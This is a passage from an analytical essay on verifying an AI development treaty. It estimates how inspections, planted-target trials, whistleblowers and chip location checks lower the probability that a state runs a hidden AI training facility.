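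Which side is right depends largely on what everyone else is doing with their chips. If a treaty lets open projects advance under supervision, as Plan A does, a hidden facility with a small fraction of their computing power will probably stay behind them. If the treaty stops all frontier development for many years, the same facility could slowly improve its algorithms and eventually overtake the states that had stopped. A complete halt therefore requires a lower residual probability of a hidden facility than a managed slowdown does, even though a halt may be simpler to describe and enforce. Critics of both approaches worry that somebody will discover a method so efficient that even a facility with a modest number of chips would be dangerous under any treaty. Such small facilities are also the ones for which b is largest.

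How soon inspectors would find a facility also matters. A facility found after six months may have done little harm if training a dangerous system takes three years, but a great deal if it takes three months. A government could reasonably accept a higher probability that a facility exists today if it were confident that inspectors would find the facility in time.

Governments also have to consider what they would reveal to inspectors. Daley points out that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that limiting this exposure leaves more uncertainty. Domestic opponents of an agreement can cite that uncertainty to demand further inspections. Since both sides would normally have to accept the same rules, a state that wants the remaining probability that its rival has a hidden facility to be below 0.1% has to decide how much of its own territory and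 industry to open in return.

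## Which further checks still add assurance

The assurance a further check adds depends on how likely it is to find a hidden facility that every earlier check has missed. Its overall detection probability is a poor guide to this, because the facilities it is good at finding may be the ones that earlier inspections have already ruled out.

### An eleventh inspection or a different check

Suppose ten inspections have come back clean and the blind share is 10%. The probability of a hidden facility is then 1.108%, and any facility that exists is 99% likely to be of the blind kind. How much assurance another clean result adds depends on the check that produces it.

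| Next check, if it also comes back clean | Probability of a hidden facility afterwards |
|---|---|
| An eleventh inspection of the same kind | 1.104% |
| A perfect version of the same inspection, which never misses a findable facility | 1.099% |
| A different check with a 1% chance of finding any facility, including the blind kind | 1.097% |
| A different check with a 30% chance of finding any facility, including the blind kind | 0.778% |

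The 30% check lowers the probability nearly 70 times as much as an eleventh ordinary inspection. Even the 1% check lowers it slightly more than perfecting the old method would. If no inspections had taken place, the ordinary inspection would be the better choice, since it would lower the probability from 10% to 5.8%, while the 30% check would lower it only to 7.2%. The weaker check is useful here because it can reveal cheating that repeated ordinary inspections would miss, just as road tests could reveal Volkswagen's cheating when no number of laboratory tests would.

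Repeating the new check helps if each use has an independent chance of detecting a facility. If that chance is 30%, seven clean results bring the probability below 0.1%. But suppose the new check is a network of seismic sensors that covers 30% of the country's disused mines and reliably detects machinery in those. A second year without a detection then adds no evidence about facilities that already existed in the first year, and the probability stays at about 0.8% until inspectors extend the network or try something else.

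### When varied evidence confirms more

The general principle, which philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than similar evidence does, other things being equal. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) shows that the thesis can fail if the instruments are not fully reliable.

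Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, gives a simplified version of their model, which fits inspections well if the hypothesis is that no hidden facility exists. Each method is reliable with probability ρ, and a reliable method is always right. The result of an unreliable method has nothing to do with whether a facility exists, and it comes out clean with probability α. The likelihood ratio of two clean results is then

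two different methods: [α(1 − ρ)]² / [ρ + α(1 − ρ)]²

the same method twice: α²(1 − ρ) / [ρ + α²(1 − ρ)]

The formulas differ because a method used twice is either reliable both times or unreliable both times. Two different methods provide more assurance than one method used twice only if (1 − α)(1 − ρ) is less than one half. The thesis therefore fails when people have little trust in their instruments (low ρ) and expect an unreliable one to raise many false alarms (low α).

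Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable (ρ), and an unreliable one has a 20% chance of reporting clean (α). An unreliable instrument then has only a 4% chance of reporting clean twice, so two clean results from one instrument are good evidence that it works and therefore that there is no facility. They lower the probability of a facility from 10% to 1.5%, whereas one clean result from each of two instruments lowers it to 2.1%.

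Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science rarely give random answers. If a hidden bias has distorted a correlation, computing it again from the same data will give the same wrong answer. He also discusses OPERA, a group of physicists who in 2011 seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light because of a fault in their equipment. He argues that repeating the experiment with the same setup would have convinced nobody. A second group, ICARUS, could add evidence because it had a different detector, though it used the same neutrino beam.

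He therefore changes one assumption, so that an unreliable source is biased towards one answer and gives it every time. Using the same source again then adds nothing, and different sources are always better.

| Probability of a hidden facility after two clean results | Two different methods | Same method twice, random errors | Same method twice, constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 20%, α = 20% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
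| ρ = 50%, α = 100% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Most real sources are partly dependent, as the two neutrino experiments were. When Claveau extends his model to cover such sources, the thesis fails again in some cases, but only if each source has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. In one such case, a second agreeing report makes the hypothesis less likely because it suggests that both sources share a bias.

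It is unclear how much weight these exceptions deserve. Claveau measures independence on a scale from 0 to 1, and his formulas give impossible results for some values. With ρ at 2%, α at 90% and independence at 0.1, the probability that one source is reliable and the other biased towards a clean result is slightly negative. More generally, Osimani and Landes find in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the value of agreeing results depends on how one models unreliability.

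This dispute matters less for inspections than it might seem. A satellite that cannot see into a mine will nearly always report nothing there, so α is close to 100%, as in the last row of the table. Using different methods is then better than repeating one, whichever model is used. Partial independence also helps. In Claveau's extended model, with that row's values, two methods halfway between fully dependent and fully independent would leave a probability of 3.8%.

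### Hiding a known target

To apply this, an inspectorate has to know how much its methods overlap. It can find out by hiding targets without telling the searchers and counting how often they miss them. Planted targets did little to make breast-screening staff more attentive, but they are hard to replace as a way to measure detection.

In a well-known example, undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through security checkpoints at American airports. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) cites officials who said screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an investigator set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

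Three successes in 70 suggest a detection probability of about 4%. If the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 12%. Even at 12%, one clean result would lower a 10% suspicion only to 8.9%. The agency screened about two million passengers a day, but it could hardly have learned this from that work, because nobody reports the weapons that get through. Because the figures are classified, John Roth, the department's inspector general, told the Senate only that the results were "troubling and disappointing" (Roth, 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*).

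Planted tests can also show whether money spent on detection has worked. Fishel and colleagues report that an earlier series of tests on checked-baggage screening found no noticeable improvement since the previous review, although the agency had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training in that time. Bach (2017), in *TSA Airport Checks Are ‘Disturbingly’ Bad at Spotting Weapons*, quotes a source who put the failure rate at around 80% when the checkpoint tests were repeated in 2017. That may be progress, or the investigators may have carried different items. In testimony two years later, the inspector general's office still described the problems as persistent (DHS OIG, 2019).

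Officials disagreed about how skilled the testers were. In 2013, the head of the airport security agency called its own testers "super terrorists" who knew the procedures better than any real attacker could. After the 2015 results, the department suggested that these testers, too, had special training. Roth replied that they were auditors with no background in such work (The Washington Times, 2015). If he was right, the tests probably understated the danger, since a trained attacker should do at least as well as an auditor.

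The tests can also be poor. In 2015, the airport security agency found deficiencies in its own covert testing process, according to the congressional watchdog (GAO, 2019).

Arms control has larger exercises, but they measure something else. In October and November 2026, the organization that prepares to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty rehearsed an inspection in the Namibian desert. About 250 experts took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Teams searched some 900 square kilometers for planted sites (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). The scenario was fictional, the data were artificial, and there was no radioactive material to find (Namib Times, *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight*, 2026).

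An exercise like this is a good test of equipment, logistics and teamwork. It can't estimate d well, because it takes place about once a decade (the earlier ones were in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014) and everyone involved knows it is an exercise. De Silva (2025), in *Bridging the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, considers some artificiality inevitable.

### What a trial with a disguised AI cluster would measure

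A friendly government could run a similar trial for AI before any treaty exists. It could put 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a cold store, install a generator, and tell none of the analysts who search that country. The analysts would continue their usual work, since people who know a target exists search differently. The organizers would record which methods flagged the building, whether anyone followed up, and how long it took. They would also need to include some real cold stores for comparison, because otherwise an analyst could score perfectly by flagging everything.

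A cheaper version of the test could use electric heaters instead of chips. A megawatt of heaters needs as much power and cooling as a megawatt of chips, so this version would test satellite images and electricity records equally well. It would not test chip accounts or whistleblowers.

The most valuable result would be how often the methods miss the same sites. Suppose two methods each search for 40 planted sites and each miss 20. If they failed independently, they would miss about 10 of the same sites. If they miss 16 of the same sites, the second method has found only four of the 20 that the first missed. Its chance of finding a site that the first missed is therefore 20%, although its overall detection probability is 50%. Reporting only how many sites each method found would not show this.

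Showing that the blind share b is below 0.9% would take hundreds of test facilities, but a much smaller trial could almost rule out a very large one. If b were 60% among sites of the kind tested, inspectors would have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of finding all ten of ten planted sites. If they did find all ten, a blind share that high would be very unlikely, though 10% would still be quite possible. In the standing example, the floor is 6.3% with a blind share of 60% and 1.1% with a blind share of 10%, so even a ten-site trial could be worth the cost.

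The restriction "among sites of that kind" matters because a friendly evader may be easier to catch than a state. The organizers of a trial have months and a modest budget, while a state might prepare for years. The organizers also have to obey building regulations, can't threaten their staff, and can't easily buy smuggled chips. They have probably read the same papers as the inspectors, so they will tend to choose hiding places that the inspectors have thought of. One remedy is to hire people from outside the field and reward them for every month that their site stays hidden.

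A friendly evader can also be too hard to catch, if the organizers know exactly which buildings the analysts will examine. On balance, though, a miss is more informative than a success. If an amateur with a small budget can hide a cluster, a determined state almost certainly can too, but finding the amateur's cluster is only weak evidence that analysts could find the state's. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and red teaming, in which a friendly team tries to defeat the system. They expect that evaders will be able to get around the chip-based layers of verification until this work has made substantial progress.

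### Four checks and the numbers they change

Four proposals come up often, and they affect different parts of the calculation.

| Check | What it mainly changes | Facilities it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random unannounced visits | d, and b for facilities that rely on a known schedule | Those in places that inspectors may not enter |
| New methods applied to old images | b | Those that never showed from above |
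| Whistleblowers | b, and the chance of a new start | Those with a small, loyal staff |
| Chip location checks | The chance of a new start | Those whose chips were never in the system |

**Random visits.** With one visit a year on a known date, a developer can complete a hundred-day training run between visits and have no chance of being caught. If inspectors instead come at random times, once a year on average, there is a 24% chance that at least one visit falls within the run. If each visit has a 50% chance of exposing the run, the chance of detection is about 13%. An average of four random visits a year would raise it to 42%.

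The timing has to be truly random for this to work. An inspectorate with a limited budget will be tempted to wait at least a few months before returning to a site, and the operators would soon notice that they are safe from inspection during that time.

Re-examining old images can still add assurance, because a builder can't go back and disguise a site against tools developed after construction. An analyst with a new classifier could search images from several years ago and find the excavation for a hall that is now underground. Someone who hasn't seen the images before can also help, as when American veterans recognized Iraq's plant at Tarmiya from the inspectors' photographs.

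Re-examining old images helps only when inspectors have a new method or new knowledge, and it can't reveal facilities started after the images were taken. But it needs no permission from the host, and an inspectorate can prepare for it cheaply by keeping everything it collects. The same applies to electricity records and to the tracks of cable-laying ships, which may one day be the only trace of an underwater site.

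Whistleblowers can still expose a hidden facility because the people inside know what it is, however well it is disguised. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, though a small, loyal staff could defeat them.

Suppose that each member of staff has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of reporting the facility, independently of the others. With 300 staff, the chance of at least one report is 26% within a year and 95% within ten years. With 30 staff, it is 3% and 26%. The chance of detection therefore grows with time, whereas repeated inspections of a well-disguised building add almost nothing to it. These figures again depend on independence, which fails if one effective security service frightens all 300 people at once. The prospect of a leak may also deter some states from building a new facility.

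A silent whistleblower line may simply be dead, so inspectors should arrange occasional test reports from inside the country and check that they arrive.

**Chip location checks.** *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, assesses ways to confirm where exported AI chips are. It favors a timing method, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer without stealing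 the chip's identity.

The researchers compared costs across more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method in any of these scenarios. CSET nevertheless warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and expects them mainly to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive.

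The shortcomings are greater for an agreement on AI training. The CSET study is about chips that leave the country where they are supposed to be, but a state that hides its own chips at home may move them only 50 kilometers, which a limit of 1,500 kilometers will not reveal. It could also disconnect them, and the checks would then show that chips had gone missing but not where they went. Chips bought before the checks began, or made without the feature, would never appear.

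Location checks would therefore do little about an old hidden facility, but they could make a new one harder to start. In the ageing example, a 2% chance each year that a new facility would be started kept the probability of a hidden facility between 2% and 4%. If three quarters of new facilities would need chips that the system tracks, and their builders gave up, that yearly chance would fall to 0.5%, and the probability of a hidden facility would settle between 0.5% and 1%. That is as much as four inspections a year would achieve, and later clean results would also stay informative for longer.

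### Checks that states may refuse

The checks that would add the most assurance are often the ones states least want to accept. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the rarity this way. In Daley's summary, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other, and for many weapons there may be no such level.

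An American trial in 1967 ran into both problems at once. It was part of Cloud Gap, a program the United States set up in 1963 to test possible arms control measures. Inspectors used radiation detectors, X-ray pictures and laboratory analysis to monitor a demonstration of nuclear weapons being destroyed, as Aftergood describes in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*. The organizers had included fake weapons, so this was also a planted test. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose plants took part, noted that even with X-ray pictures, inspectors did not always tell the real weapons from the fakes (AEC (1967)). Yet a later official report, quoted in FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, found that the procedure would reveal many classified details even at the lowest level of access.

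Letting inspectors enter any building at short notice is probably the most useful check against hidden AI facilities, because they could reach whatever the other methods miss. It would also expose military laboratories, code-breaking centers and company secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Whistleblower channels carry a similar risk, which is why Baker and colleagues want them to be narrow and private. Searching old satellite images places almost no burden on the host, but a state that presents the evidence may reveal how good its satellites are.

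The conflict remains even with better analysis. Daley points out that improved AI tools let inspectors detect more violations from the same data, but also infer more about everything else. A host that would have allowed a certain sensor in 2020 might reasonably refuse it now.

States can sometimes learn from whether another state accepts or refuses an intrusive check. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a state is guilty, and that 40% of innocent states would accept the check but only 10% of guilty ones would. Acceptance alone would lower the estimated chance of guilt to 2.7%. A refusal would raise it only to 14%, because innocent states often refuse too. These figures assume that guilty states fear the check. A state that is sure its site is undetectable would accept readily, as Iraq did when it stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

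Measuring the power supply may be enough to rule out the largest facilities, so a host could let inspectors do this at a secret military base without letting them inside. A cluster of 300,000 H100s would need roughly 450 to 600 MW. If the base's supply can carry only 20 MW, and there is no large power station on the site, the base cannot contain such a cluster. At the same rate, a thousand H100s would need only 1.5 to 2 MW, which many bases use for ordinary purposes, so inspectors would have to go inside to rule out a facility of that size.
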